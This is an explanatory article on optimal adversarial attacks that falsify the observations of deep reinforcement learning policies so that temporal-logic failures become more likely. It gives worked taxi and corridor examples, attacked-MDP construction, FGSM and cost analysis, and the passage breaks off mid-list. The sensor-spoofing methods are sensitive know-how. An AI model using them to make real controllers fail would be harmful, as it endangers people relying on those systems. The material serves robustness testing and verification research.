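# Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Temporal Logic Properties of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies

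## What does it mean to attack a temporal logic property of a policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, and it gradually learns to act so that its total reward is high. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and a small, well-chosen change to the network's input can change its output. Someone who can tamper with what the agent observes can therefore make it act wrongly without changing the policy itself.

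An attack on a temporal logic property alters a policy's observations to make a chosen statement about what happens over time more or less likely to be true. Temporal logic is a formal notation for such statements, such as "the car never collides within 100 steps". The optimal attack shifts this probability the most within a fixed limit on how much the observations may change. Most adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning policies have the broader aim of minimizing the total reward.

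### A taxi, its policy and the chain they form

Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, explained the idea with a taxi on a small grid. The taxi must carry passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. Its tank holds ten units, one cell has a gas station, and a run ends when the taxi finishes two jobs or runs out of fuel. The state is a list of whole numbers, called features, that give the taxi's position, the passenger's location and destination, the fuel level, whether a passenger is on board, and how many jobs are done. The six actions are driving north, east, south or west, picking up a passenger, and dropping one off.

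A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem mathematically. It consists of a set of states S with an initial state s₀, a set of actions, a function T that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the taxi example, randomness arises when a job ends, because the next passenger appears at random at one of several locations.

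A policy π determines what the taxi does in the MDP by assigning one action π(s) to each state s. Fixing π turns the MDP into an induced Markov chain, a model with states and probabilities but no choices. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) described a tool that builds this chain step by step. The tool starts at the initial state, queries the neural network for an action, adds only the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for every new state until none is left. The full taxi MDP has 8,576 states, while the chain induced by one trained policy has 252.

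A probabilistic model checker can then analyze the chain, computing probabilities from the whole model instead of estimating them from sampled runs. For that taxi policy, the model checker Storm computed a probability of 1 for finishing both jobs and 0 for running out of fuel. In a more random environment, a simulated frozen lake where a move goes as intended only a third of the time, a trained policy still ended up in the water with probability 0.18.

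*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) has since applied the method beyond toy grids, to policies that choose treatments for intensive-care patients. There, the tool also attaches readable labels to the numbered states, so that clinicians can ask about a patient's condition instead of a state number. Temporal logic formulas are built from such labels, which are called atomic propositions. In the taxi example, *empty* (no fuel) and *pass* (passenger on board) are two of them.

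### Statements about time

Four operators turn labels into statements about a whole run. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives their standard meanings. In the table, ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Symbol | When it is true | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | X or ○ | the statement holds at the next step | X *pass*: one step from now a passenger is on board |
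| eventually | F or ◇ | the statement holds now or at some later step | F *empty*: the taxi runs dry sooner or later |
| always | G or □ | the statement holds now and at every later step | G ¬*empty*: the taxi never runs dry |
| until | U | the first statement holds at every step until the second comes true, which it must do | ¬*empty* U *jobs = 2*: the taxi finishes both jobs before it can run dry |

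The operators combine with each other and with ∧, which means "and". F(*empty* ∧ *pass*) is true of a run in which the taxi is at some point out of fuel while carrying a passenger. A subscript sets a deadline, so F≤100 *collision* means a collision within the first 100 steps.

Each of these formulas is true or false of a single run, but a policy in a random environment can produce many different runs. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, therefore has an operator P that places a threshold on the probability of the runs that satisfy a formula. Katoen calls it the main operator of the language in his lecture notes, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. For example, the requirement P<0.01(F≤100 *collision*) holds when the probability of a collision within 100 steps is below 0.01. Without the threshold, P(F≤100 *collision*)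 is the probability itself, which the attacker wants to change.

Strictly speaking, PCTL requires a P in front of every temporal operator, so G cannot stand directly inside U. Gross and colleagues use a looser grammar, which allows taxi formulas such as *fuel ≥ 4* U G(*jobs = 1* ∧ ¬*empty* ∧ *pass*). This formula holds when the fuel stays at four or more until a point from which the taxi, with one job done, drives around forever with its second passenger on board. It belongs to the larger logic PCTL*, but the attack only requires that the formula have a well-defined probability, which it does.

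Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas describe real-valued signals, such as speed or distance, using operators with time intervals attached. A run either satisfies or violates a formula, and it also has a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of that value is the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula.

### What the attacker may change

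In this literature, the attacker changes the sensor readings before they reach the policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave this setting its usual mathematical form in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step, the environment is in a true state s. The attacker shows the policy a false state δ(s) instead, the policy chooses the action π(δ(s)), and the environment transitions from s under that action. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading and drives into a wall, even though its plan may be faultless for the position the GPS reported.

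The problem is trivial if the attacker can show the policy any state. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow only false states δ(s) from a perturbation set B(s), which usually contains the states close to the true state s. The common choice is an ε-ball in the maximum norm, ‖δ(s) − s‖∞ ≤ ε, so no feature may differ from its true value by more than ε.

Suppose the taxi has three units of fuel left and ε is 2. The attacker can then report any fuel level from one to five. If it reports five, the policy may send the taxi towards a passenger when it should go to the gas station. The attack does not change the real fuel level, which keeps falling as before. The reported level must stay within two units of the real one at every step, but a series of small errors can still leave the taxi unable to get back to the gas station.

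How large a change a given ε allows depends on the features. A change of one is a tenth of the taxi's tank for the fuel feature, but it reverses a yes-or-no feature. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies its limit to the raw coordinates, before the victim rescales them, and notes that this makes budgets specific to each environment. Comparing values of ε across environments is therefore mostly meaningless.

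Several other attacks go by similar names and work differently:

- An attack on actions leaves the observation alone and changes the command after the policy has chosen it. The taxi's network correctly outputs "north" and the wheels go east.
- Poisoning takes place during training. The attacker corrupts the experience or the rewards from which the agent learns, and the result is a different policy. In an observation attack the policy is already finished, and it is the same policy afterwards.
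- An opposing agent acts in the same world as the victim, for instance a second car that blocks the taxi's road. Both may see the true state, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and the opponent's moves really do change it.

A change in the environment, such as a heavier vehicle or a slipperier road, is a separate case because the agent observes correctly but the transition probabilities are no longer those it trained on. Recent work still distinguishes these cases. *MDRC* (2026), on a defence for traffic-signal controllers, limits the attacker to the observations and excludes attacks on the controller's logic and parameters, rewards, training data and physical actuators.

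Gross and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows both the weights of the policy's network and the MDP of the environment. That much knowledge is more realistic for an engineer looking for the worst case before deployment than for an outsider.

### The fast gradient sign method

Someone still has to find a false observation that changes the action. The cheapest common technique is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which came from image classification. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, explain it from the linear case. If a function is g(x) = wᵀx and each entry of x may change by at most ε, the largest increase comes from shifting every entry by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance it often behaves as if it were, so the gradient can stand in for the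 weights:

δ(s) = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s, a))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, J is a loss function, ∇ₛ J is its gradient with respect to the observation, and a is the action the policy would take in s without an attack. The loss is small when the network gives a high weight to a, so raising the loss lowers that weight. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, so the method is fast. If a policy takes the action with the highest estimated value, its output is constant almost everywhere and the gradient there is zero. For such policies, Huang and colleagues first turn the estimated values into probabilities and take the gradient of those.

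FGSM in this form sets a to the policy's own preferred action, treats that action as correct, and pushes the policy away from it. The formula doesn't account for which action the policy takes instead or what happens afterwards. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, illustrate this with a car approaching an obstacle, where an attack that makes the car swerve right instead of left has fooled the controller, but nothing bad has happened.

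The method can even keep the victim out of the worst outcome. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a grid in which the best route and the worst route both pass through one particular cell and both leave it to the right. The best policy goes right there. An attack that always pushes the policy off its preferred action makes it less likely to go right, and so steers it away from the very cell where it would have lost most. This is an existence proof with a grid built for the purpose, and it gives no idea how often the problem arises in practice. But the taxi has the same structure. For it to run dry with a passenger on board it must first find a passenger and pick them up, which is what a good policy does anyway, and an attacker who wants that particular failure has to leave the policy alone for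 the first part of the run. (FGSM can also pull a policy towards an action of the attacker's choosing, if the loss refers to that action instead. Then something else has to say which action to choose.)

### From lost reward to chosen failures

In February 2017, Huang and colleagues were the first to use adversarial examples against trained reinforcement learning policies. They attacked policies for four Atari games, which had been learned with three algorithms, and measured the drop in score. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. A change that small is lost when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format.

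Most later work kept reward as the measure of success. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) defines the aim of an attack in reinforcement learning as finding perturbations that minimise the accumulated reward, on the assumption that misguided actions reduce it. *Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning with Static Reward Impact Map* (Chan, Wang and Yeung, 2020) kept that aim but refined the choice of target. Its method attacks one part of the observation at a time, which can be as small as a single feature, over several complete runs and records how much reward the victim loses. It then attacks the deployed policy only through the part that caused the largest loss. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) accordingly lists the method among attacks that optimise an adversarial reward.

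In December 2022, Dennis Gross, Thiago Simão, Nils Jansen and Guillermo Pérez kept this ranking of features but replaced the lost reward with the change in a PCTL probability. They claimed that no earlier attack let the adversary target temporal logic properties of reinforcement learning policies, and repeated the claim in the version published at ICAART 2023, a conference on agents and artificial intelligence.

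The claim is probably right as worded, but there was more related work than it suggests. Lin and colleagues' *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) described an "enchanting attack" that lures an agent to a state the attacker chooses, which is effectively an "eventually" property. In control engineering, Yaghoubi and Fainekos's *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) searched for input signals and starting conditions that make a system with a neural network controller violate an STL formula. But their networks had learned to copy existing controllers, and the search did not alter the controller's observations. Yang and Ozay searched for sensor noise and outside disturbances that together drive a system out of its safe states, and their method covers neural network controllers. In the same month as Gross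 and colleagues' paper, *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) defined an attacker who alters observations to make the agent enter an unsafe state.

None of these combined a trained reinforcement learning policy, a stochastic environment, and an attacker who can choose any PCTL property and compute how much the attack changes the property's probability.

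Gross and colleagues use a taxi example to motivate attacks on temporal logic properties. They argue that existing attacks can stop the taxi from delivering its passenger, but the attacker cannot control whether the passenger never gets picked up or gets picked up and never arrives. Temporal logic distinguishes the two outcomes. For the first job, never picking up the passenger is G ¬*pass*, and picking up the passenger without completing the job is F *pass* ∧ G(*jobs = 0*). The reward barely separates them. At each ordinary step, the taxi receives a penalty of 21 plus its distance in cells to the passenger if the cab is free, or to the destination if the passenger is on board. Fifty steps spent three cells from a waiting passenger therefore give the same total penalty, 1,200, as fifty steps spent three cells from the destination with the passenger on board.

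In the version that Gross and colleagues published at ICAART, the penalty for running out of fuel away from the gas station is 1,500, with or without a passenger. An attacker who minimises reward therefore has no reason to prefer one case to the other. A property attack can target either, because P(F(*empty* ∧ *pass*)) and P(F(*empty* ∧ ¬*pass*)) are separate probabilities.

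## How is the strongest attack formulated and computed?

An attacker who wants the taxi to run out of fuel with a passenger on board has to plan ahead. Each false observation changes the taxi's next action and therefore its position, which affects which false observations will be useful later. This sequence of decisions in a random environment can be modeled as the attacker's own MDP, and the strongest attack is an optimal solution to it.

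### The attacker's own MDP

Zhang and colleagues worked this out for attacks on reward. They add the perturbation sets B(s) to the victim's MDP and call the result a state-adversarial MDP. Two parties make choices in it, since the victim picks actions and the attacker picks false observations. If the victim keeps to a fixed policy π, they proved, the attacker's problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with these parts:

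- The states are the true states of the environment, which the attacker can see.
- In state s, the attacker chooses a false observation ŝ from B(s). This choice takes the place of an action.
- The environment and the victim together supply the transition probabilities. The victim responds to ŝ with the action π(ŝ), and the next state is s′ with probability T(s, π(ŝ), s′).
- The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with its sign reversed.

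Some victims choose actions at random, taking action a with probability π(a | ŝ). The probability of moving from s to s′ is then Σₐ π(a | ŝ) T(s, a, s′).

In the proof, the attacker may choose any state as the false observation, but receives a penalty for choosing one outside B(s). Zhang and colleagues make the penalty large enough that no later reward could offset it, so an optimal attacker always chooses a state in B(s). Standard results about MDPs then imply that an optimal attack exists and that the attacker gains nothing by choosing among false observations at random.

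Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, solved such a problem exactly on a small grid. The agent earns 1 at a target and loses 1 at each trap, and the attacker may report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one. Without an attack, the agent walks to the target. Under the optimal attack, it repeatedly runs into a trap, and its total reward falls without limit. The agent's policy was a table of the best action for each cell, with no neural network, so the weakness lay in the policy itself, which was optimal on the assumption that observations are true.

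All of this depends on the victim's policy staying the same. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the reduction to attackers who manipulate states, actions or rewards as well as observations, and showed that an attacker can plan an optimal attack in polynomial time. Finding the victim's best defence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

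### From lost reward to violation probability

For a policy with a definite action in each state, Zhang and colleagues' equation for the lowest reward that an attack can force is

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ T(s, π(ŝ), s′) [R(s, π(ŝ), s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

where the sum runs over the next states s′, R is the victim's reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

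A property attack needs a different reward. Suppose the attacker receives 1 when the run first enters a state that violates the specification, at which point the run stops, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's expected total reward is then the violation probability, provided that there is no discount. This gives the attack equation:

v(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σ T(s, π(ŝ), s′) v(s′)

with v(s) = 1 in violating states and v(s) = 0 where violation has become impossible. The value v(s) is the highest violation probability that any permitted attack can achieve from s. To compute it, one takes each false observation in turn, averages the values of the states to which the victim's response may lead, and keeps the largest average. An attacker who wants to make a desirable event less likely, such as finishing both jobs, uses the minimum instead.

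Zhang and colleagues prove that applying their equation repeatedly converges to a single solution, but the proof requires the discount factor γ to be below 1. Each application then multiplies the gap between any two candidate solutions by at most γ. Without a discount, the equation can have several solutions. For example, suppose the attacker can either keep the taxi circling in state s or send it down a road that leads to a violation with probability 0.5 and to safety otherwise. The equation becomes v(s) = max(v(s), 0.5), which both 0.5 and 0.9 satisfy.

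The correct answer is the smallest solution, here 0.5. A model checker can approach it from below by value iteration, which starts with 1 in the violating states and 0 everywhere else, then applies the equation repeatedly. To achieve this value, the attacker must choose false observations that both attain the maximum in the equation and eventually move the taxi towards a violation. In s, circling and taking the road both give 0.5 in the equation, but a taxi that circles forever never violates the property.

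### A corridor with four cells

A corridor with cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 is small enough to solve by hand. Cell 0 is the goal, cell 3 is a hazard, and a run ends in either. The agent starts in cell 1 and has two actions:

| True cell | Action | Next cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0 |
| 1 | Right | 2 with probability 0.8, 0 with probability 0.2 |
| 2 | Left | 1 with probability 0.9, 3 with probability 0.1 |
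| 2 | Right | 3 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.5 |

The policy chooses Left when it observes 1 or 2 and Right when it observes 0 or 3. Without an attack, the agent moves from cell 1 straight to the goal, and the hazard probability is 0. The policy's responses to 0 and 3 make no difference in this case, because the run ends once the agent is actually in either cell.

With ε = 1, those responses start to matter. In cell 1, the attacker may show 0, 1 or 2, and showing 0 makes the agent go Right. In cell 2, the attacker may show 1, 2 or 3, and showing 3 makes it go Right. The attacker can therefore bring about either action in either cell. Since v(0) = 0 and v(3) = 1, the attack equation becomes

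v(1) = max(0, 0.8 v(2))

v(2) = max(0.9 v(1) + 0.1, 0.5 v(1) + 0.5)

In each line, the first entry is for Left and the second for Right. In cell 2, Right is better for the attacker whenever v(1) is below 1. Substituting v(1) = 0.8 v(2) gives v(2) = 0.4 v(2) + 0.5, so v(2) = 5/6 and v(1) = 2/3. The optimal attack shows 0 in cell 1 and 3 in cell 2, and raises the hazard probability from 0 to 2/3.

If the attacker can only alter the observation in cell 1, the agent goes Left in cell 2, the second equation becomes v(2) = 0.9 v(1) + 0.1, and the solution is v(1) = 2/7. If the attacker can only alter the observation in cell 2, the hazard probability stays at 0 because the agent never reaches that cell. Altering both observations has more than twice the effect of altering only the one in cell 1.

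An attacker who looked only one step ahead would see no way to cause harm in this corridor, since neither action can lead from cell 1 directly to the hazard. Similarly, *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) notes that an attack that lowers the immediate reward is generally not optimal, because an optimal attack has to lower the reward of the entire trajectory. Solving an adversarial MDP finds the optimal attack.

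Under value iteration, the value of cell 1 is 0 after one application of the equation, 0.4 after two, 0.56 after four and 0.624 after six, and it converges to 0.667. The value after n applications is the highest probability of reaching the hazard within n steps. With a discount of γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for entering the hazard, the value of cell 1 would be about 0.53, which is no longer a probability because discounting gives later accidents less weight.

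### Permissive policies and the attacked MDP

Gross and colleagues arrived at the same optimum by a different route, which lets an existing model checker do the work. Their starting point is that a false observation affects the environment only through the action it provokes. Two false observations that lead to the same action are interchangeable, so the attacker may as well choose among actions. They collect these in a permissive policy,

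Ω(s) = {π(ŝ) : ŝ in B(s)}

which lists every action that the attacker could make the victim take in s. They leave out actions that are not available in the true state. The construction then goes as follows:

1. Build the model state by state, as COOL-MC builds an induced chain, but query the network once for each permitted false observation and add every action that it returns.
2. Give the finished model to Storm and ask for Pmax, the highest probability of the property, or Pmin, the lowest.
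3. In each state, read off the action that achieves this value and look up a false observation that provokes it.

The finished model, the attacked MDP, is an MDP rather than a Markov chain because the attacker still has a choice wherever Ω(s) contains more than one action. In the corridor, Ω(1) and Ω(2) both contain Left and Right. The unattacked chain contains only cells 1 and 0, while the attacked MDP contains all four cells, because the attack can lead the agent to cells it would never visit under the policy alone. Pmax of reaching cell 3 is 2/3, as before. Pmin of reaching the goal is 1/3, because every attacked run ends in either cell 3 or the goal.

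Gross and colleagues illustrate the procedure with five positions, x = 0 to 4, and a policy that never reaches x = 2 without an attack. With ε = 1, the maximum probability of reaching x = 2 (Pmax) is 1. To achieve this, the attacker only has to report x = 2 when the agent is at x = 1.

The shortcut through actions works because the policy is deterministic, so each observation leads to exactly one action. If the policy chooses at random, the shortcut can badly overstate the danger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a policy that chooses by a fair coin toss in every state. An attacker can't influence this policy, because its behavior doesn't depend on what it observes. In the corridor, an agent with this policy reaches the hazard with probability 1/6, whether or not it is attacked. But a permissive policy that listed every action with a positive probability would contain Left and Right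 in both cells, and the model checker would again return 2/3.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoid this error when they verify random policies without an attacker. They build a model with every action the policy might take, then weight each action's transitions by the probability that the policy takes it, which produces a Markov chain. To add an attacker, one would keep a separate choice for each false observation and weight the transitions within it, as in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

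### When the attack needs memory

For a plain reachability property such as F(*empty* ∧ *pass*), the attacker can use a fixed table with one false observation per state. This is enough because the taxi's chance of satisfying the property from a given cell, with the same fuel and the same passenger, does not depend on how it got there.

Deadlines change this. Suppose one action leads to the hazard in the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise to safety, while another leads to the hazard with certainty but takes three steps. With three or more steps left, the attacker should provoke the slow action. With one or two steps left, only the quick one can succeed. If a run can reach that state early or late, the best false observation depends on the time left. The attack equation then has a step counter:

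v_k(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σ T(s, π(ŝ), s′) v_{k−1}(s′)

The value v_k(s) is the highest probability of a violation within k steps from state s. Violating states have the value 1 for every k, and all others have v_0(s) = 0. The attacker computes the values backwards from the deadline, and the resulting table can hold a different false observation for each state and number of remaining steps.

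Gross and colleagues define an attack as a function of the state alone and extract one false observation for each state. Two of their properties, a collision and a blackout within 100 steps, have deadlines. For such a property, Pmax is the highest probability an attacker can achieve when its choices can also depend on the time step. An attacker who always uses the same false observation in a given state may not reach that probability.

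For properties about the order of events, the attacker needs a different kind of memory. For example, the attacker may want the taxi to visit the gas station first and run empty later. It should then let the taxi drive to the station, or lure it there, and keep it away after that visit. The taxi can be in the same cell with eight units of fuel both before and after the visit, so the attacker can't choose the right action from the taxi's state alone.

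The standard solution is a small automaton that follows the run and records how much of the property has come true so far. For this property it needs four states:

- *waiting*: the taxi has not visited the station yet;
- *visited*: the taxi has visited the station and still has fuel;
- *done*: the taxi ran empty after the visit;
- *failed*: the taxi ran empty without a visit.

The next step is to pair each state s of the attacked MDP with each automaton state q. In this product, the property becomes reachability of *done*, and the attack equation applies to pairs (s, q) instead of states s alone. Only the attacker uses the automaton, and the victim's policy still receives only the false observation.

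The corridor shows how much the memory can be worth. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to make a detour, first entering cell 2 and then reaching the goal. With an automaton that records whether the agent has been in cell 2, the optimal attack is as follows:

| True cell | Agent has been in cell 2 | Observation shown | Action | Probability of completing the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | Right | 0.72 |
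| 2 | yes | 2 | Left | 0.9 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | Left | 1 |

The attacker lies in cell 1 before the detour and shows the truth there afterwards. Without memory, it must treat both visits to cell 1 alike. If it always shows the truth there, the agent never enters cell 2, so the probability of completing the detour is 0. If it always lies there by showing 0, the agent heads back towards cell 2 even after visiting it, and the probability drops from 0.72 to about 0.51.

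Several of Gross and colleagues' taxi formulas are of this type, and they lack the inner P operators that strict PCTL requires. One formula, for visiting the station and then running empty, nests one "until" directly inside another. A second joins an "eventually" and an "always" with ∧, but even their own looser grammar permits ∧ only between statements about a single state. Both are formulas of linear temporal logic, which describes whole runs, placed inside a single P operator. Computing the optimum for them generally requires the automaton product.

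Inserting the missing P operators would produce legal PCTL but change the meaning. P(F(*station* ∧ P≥0.5(F *empty*))) is the probability of reaching the station in a state from which running empty is at least 50% likely, not the probability of reaching the station and then running empty. In an attacked MDP, the inner and outer values may also rest on different attacks, because the model checker evaluates the inner P separately in each state, whereas a real attacker has to carry out a single attack.

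Formulas that end in "always", such as the one in which the taxi drives around forever with its second passenger, need one more step because no finite part of a run can show that something holds forever. The model checker searches the product for groups of states in which the attacker can keep the run indefinitely without violating the property, then maximises the probability of reaching one of these groups.

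### What the optimum depends on

The computed attack is optimal for a specific model, perturbation set and property. Changing any of these can change the attack and its success.

The transition probabilities come from the model, so errors in them can affect the result. If Right in cell 1 of the corridor leads to cell 2 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, and to the goal otherwise, the optimal attack shows the same false observations, but the hazard probability is 1/3 instead of 2/3. An engineer using the wrong figure would find the right attack but misjudge the risk by a factor of two. In other environments, the optimal attack could change too. The formulation also assumes that the attacker always sees the true state, which is a strong assumption for an outsider with access to a single sensor.

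The robustness checker by Gross and colleagues allows changes to only one chosen feature at a time, so its optimum is the best attack through that feature. An attacker who can change the reported position and fuel together can use any attack on either feature alone, as well as many others, so the optimum for that attacker is at least as high and may be higher.

A larger perturbation set does not always make the attack stronger, however. In the corridor, raising ε from 1 to 2 leaves the optimum at 2/3, because ε = 1 already lets the attacker cause either action in either cell. Even setting the actions directly would not raise the probability of reaching the hazard above 2/3, and the agent's remaining 1/3 chance of avoiding it comes from the environment.

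The model checker optimises the property formula exactly as it is written. Gross and colleagues' second station formula contains G¬(x ≠ 1 ∧ y ≠ 2), where the gas station is at x = 1 and y = 2. This part requires the taxi to stay in column 1 or row 2 for the whole run. If they meant that the taxi never visits the station, it should be G¬(x = 1 ∧ y = 2), and the best attack may be different.

Some work also calls an attack "optimal" when a neural network learns it by trial and error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put the word in quotation marks in that case, because a learned attack follows the same formulation but is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

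### What the computation costs

Most of the computation goes into finding which actions the attacker can make the victim take. Suppose the observation has ten whole-number features and ε is 1. Each feature can keep its value, rise by one or fall by one, which gives up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 false observations for a single state, and the network has to process each one. With ε = 2, there are up to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. An attack on a single feature with ε = 1 needs only three queries per state, which helps explain why Gross and colleagues restricted their checker in this way.

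The finished model still has few choices in each state, because Ω(s) cannot contain more actions than the victim has (six for the taxi), however many false observations there are. Neighbouring states also share many false observations, so the program can store the network's outputs and reuse them. It can stop early in a state once it has found every available action. But to establish that the attacker *cannot* cause a certain action, it has to check the whole set of false observations or prove this by analysing the network itself.

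The number of states sets the other limit. In the COOL-MC repository, Gross and colleagues give figures for a collision-avoidance task on a larger grid, run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| | Full MDP | Chain induced by a policy |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1,077,628 | 100,000 |
| Transitions | 118,595,768 | 2,574,532 |

Storm could not check the full MDP on that machine, but the induced chain took 96 seconds to build and under three seconds to check. These figures are for an unattacked policy that had trained for only two episodes. An attack restores some of the choices that the policy had removed. The attacked MDP contains the whole induced chain, because the attacker may always show the policy the true state, and it is never larger than the full MDP. For this task, its size would lie between the two, and a strong attacker could push it towards the size of the full MDP.

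Gross and Spieker's measurements illustrate how fast a model can grow when it keeps several actions per state. In a smaller collision-avoidance task, following only the policy's most probable action produced 625 states and 8,698 transitions. Including every action the policy might take produced 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and the total time rose from 1.5 seconds to 1,325 seconds. The extra actions came from the policy's own randomness rather than an attacker, but they enlarge the model in the same way. Nearly all of the time went into building the model rather than checking it.

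The full single-feature computation took between 2 and 65 seconds on the small environments in Gross and colleagues' attack experiments. They note that their less demanding attack, which fixes the false observation in advance and so builds only a Markov chain, can handle larger environments before memory runs out.

McMahan and colleagues' polynomial-time result does not remove this obstacle, because the time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with ten values each allow ten billion combinations. Adding an automaton multiplies the number of states again. A deadline of 100 steps requires 100 rounds of calculation, and to use the result, the attacker needs a separate table of false observations from each round.

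Gross and Spieker's method requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory, and so does the attacked MDP. A policy that remembers earlier observations could react differently to the same false observation at different times, so the model's state would have to include the policy's memory. Real-valued speeds and distances would have to be rounded to a finite grid, and the resulting attack would be optimal only for the rounded model.

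Researchers have computed similar attacks on controllers that follow a designed rule instead of a learned one. Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems*, insert and delete sensor events so that a system enters an unsafe state without its supervisor noticing. Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025), in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, lure a robot to a decoy goal, but their attacker must choose one set of alterations before the run and stay within a limited budget. Rahmani, Ahadi and Fu (2023), in *Optimal Sensor Deception to Deviate from an Allowed Itinerary*, look for the alterations that require the fewest resources to make a forbidden route look like an allowed one. The last two problems are NP-hard. The attack equation avoids that difficulty because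 a false observation in one state doesn't use up anything the attacker needs in another.

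## How close does attacking one feature come to the optimum?

Building the full attacked MDP takes a lot of memory, so Gross and colleagues also proposed a less memory-intensive attack that alters a single feature with FGSM. In December 2022 they reported nine tests comparing it with the exact optimum for the same feature. It matched the optimum in four tests and achieved between a tenth and just over half of it in the other five.

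### The property impact attack

The attack relies on a measure called property impact, which is the absolute change in a property's probability when an attacker alters one observation feature throughout a run. For a trained policy π, a property φ and a limit ε, the procedure is as follows:

1. Build the Markov chain that the policy induces without an attack, and let the model checker compute the probability r of φ.
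2. Pick a feature f. Build the chain again, but in every state apply FGSM to f before querying the policy, and follow whichever action the policy returns.
3. Compute the probability r_adv of φ in this new chain.
4. Take |r − r_adv| as the property impact of f.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other feature, then attack the deployed policy through the feature with the largest impact.

FGSM on one feature f applies the usual formula to f alone, adding or subtracting ε depending on the sign of the gradient. With three units of fuel in the tank and ε = 2, the attack changes the reading to either one or five. Each state then has one false observation, so step 2 produces an ordinary Markov chain. The taxi's observation has ten features, so ranking them takes eleven chains, one without an attack and one for each feature. Gross and colleagues note that any other method of finding a false observation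 could replace FGSM in step 2.

### Ranking features by reward instead

The idea of ranking features comes from the static reward impact map of Chan and colleagues. As Gross and colleagues describe it, the attacker applies FGSM to one feature at every step and estimates the reward lost through that feature from N runs, repeating this for each feature. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides attacks on reinforcement learning policies into gradient-based and reward-based ones. The map draws on both, using the gradient to determine how a feature changes and the measured loss of reward to determine which feature to change.

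The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) names the time needed to generate the map as the method's limitation. Sampling also introduces error. With 300 runs, an estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of about 0.03. Rare events are harder to estimate. There is about a 74% chance that an event with probability 0.001 never occurs in 300 runs, which makes the estimate 0.

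Model checking has no sampling error. In March 2026, Gross and colleagues used it to compute a failure probability of 3.55% for a policy that schedules bridge maintenance. An estimate from 300 sampled runs would typically be off by about one percentage point. The computed figure is exact for the model, but not necessarily for real bridges.

Gross and colleagues compared the two methods on Freeway, an Atari game that Chan and colleagues had also used to test their map. The player moves a chicken across a road full of traffic. Gross and colleagues simplified the game by keeping the chicken in the middle column and using a smaller image. Crossing the road earns a reward of 1, and a run ends when the chicken gets across or a car hits it. They calculated the impact of each pixel with ε = 1 and took N = 300 samples per pixel for the reward map.

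The two maps look similar. In both, the pixels with the largest impact lie on the chicken's path.

This agreement is expected because both methods measure the same quantity, one by sampling and the other exactly. A run earns 1 if the chicken crosses and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward without a discount is P(F *crossed*). The test is a useful check on the implementation, but it can't show how well the method works for properties that the reward doesn't capture. Gross and colleagues also rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison covers the pattern of impacts but not their size, and they give no numerical measure of agreement.

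### Nine tests against the exact optimum

For the main comparison, Gross and colleagues trained one policy in each of four environments with deep Q-learning, which teaches a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. Every network had four layers of 512 neurons. Training took 60,000 episodes for the taxi, 10,000 for the stock market and 5,000 for each of the other two. All runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the impacts vary between policies trained the same way.

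Besides the taxi, the environments were:

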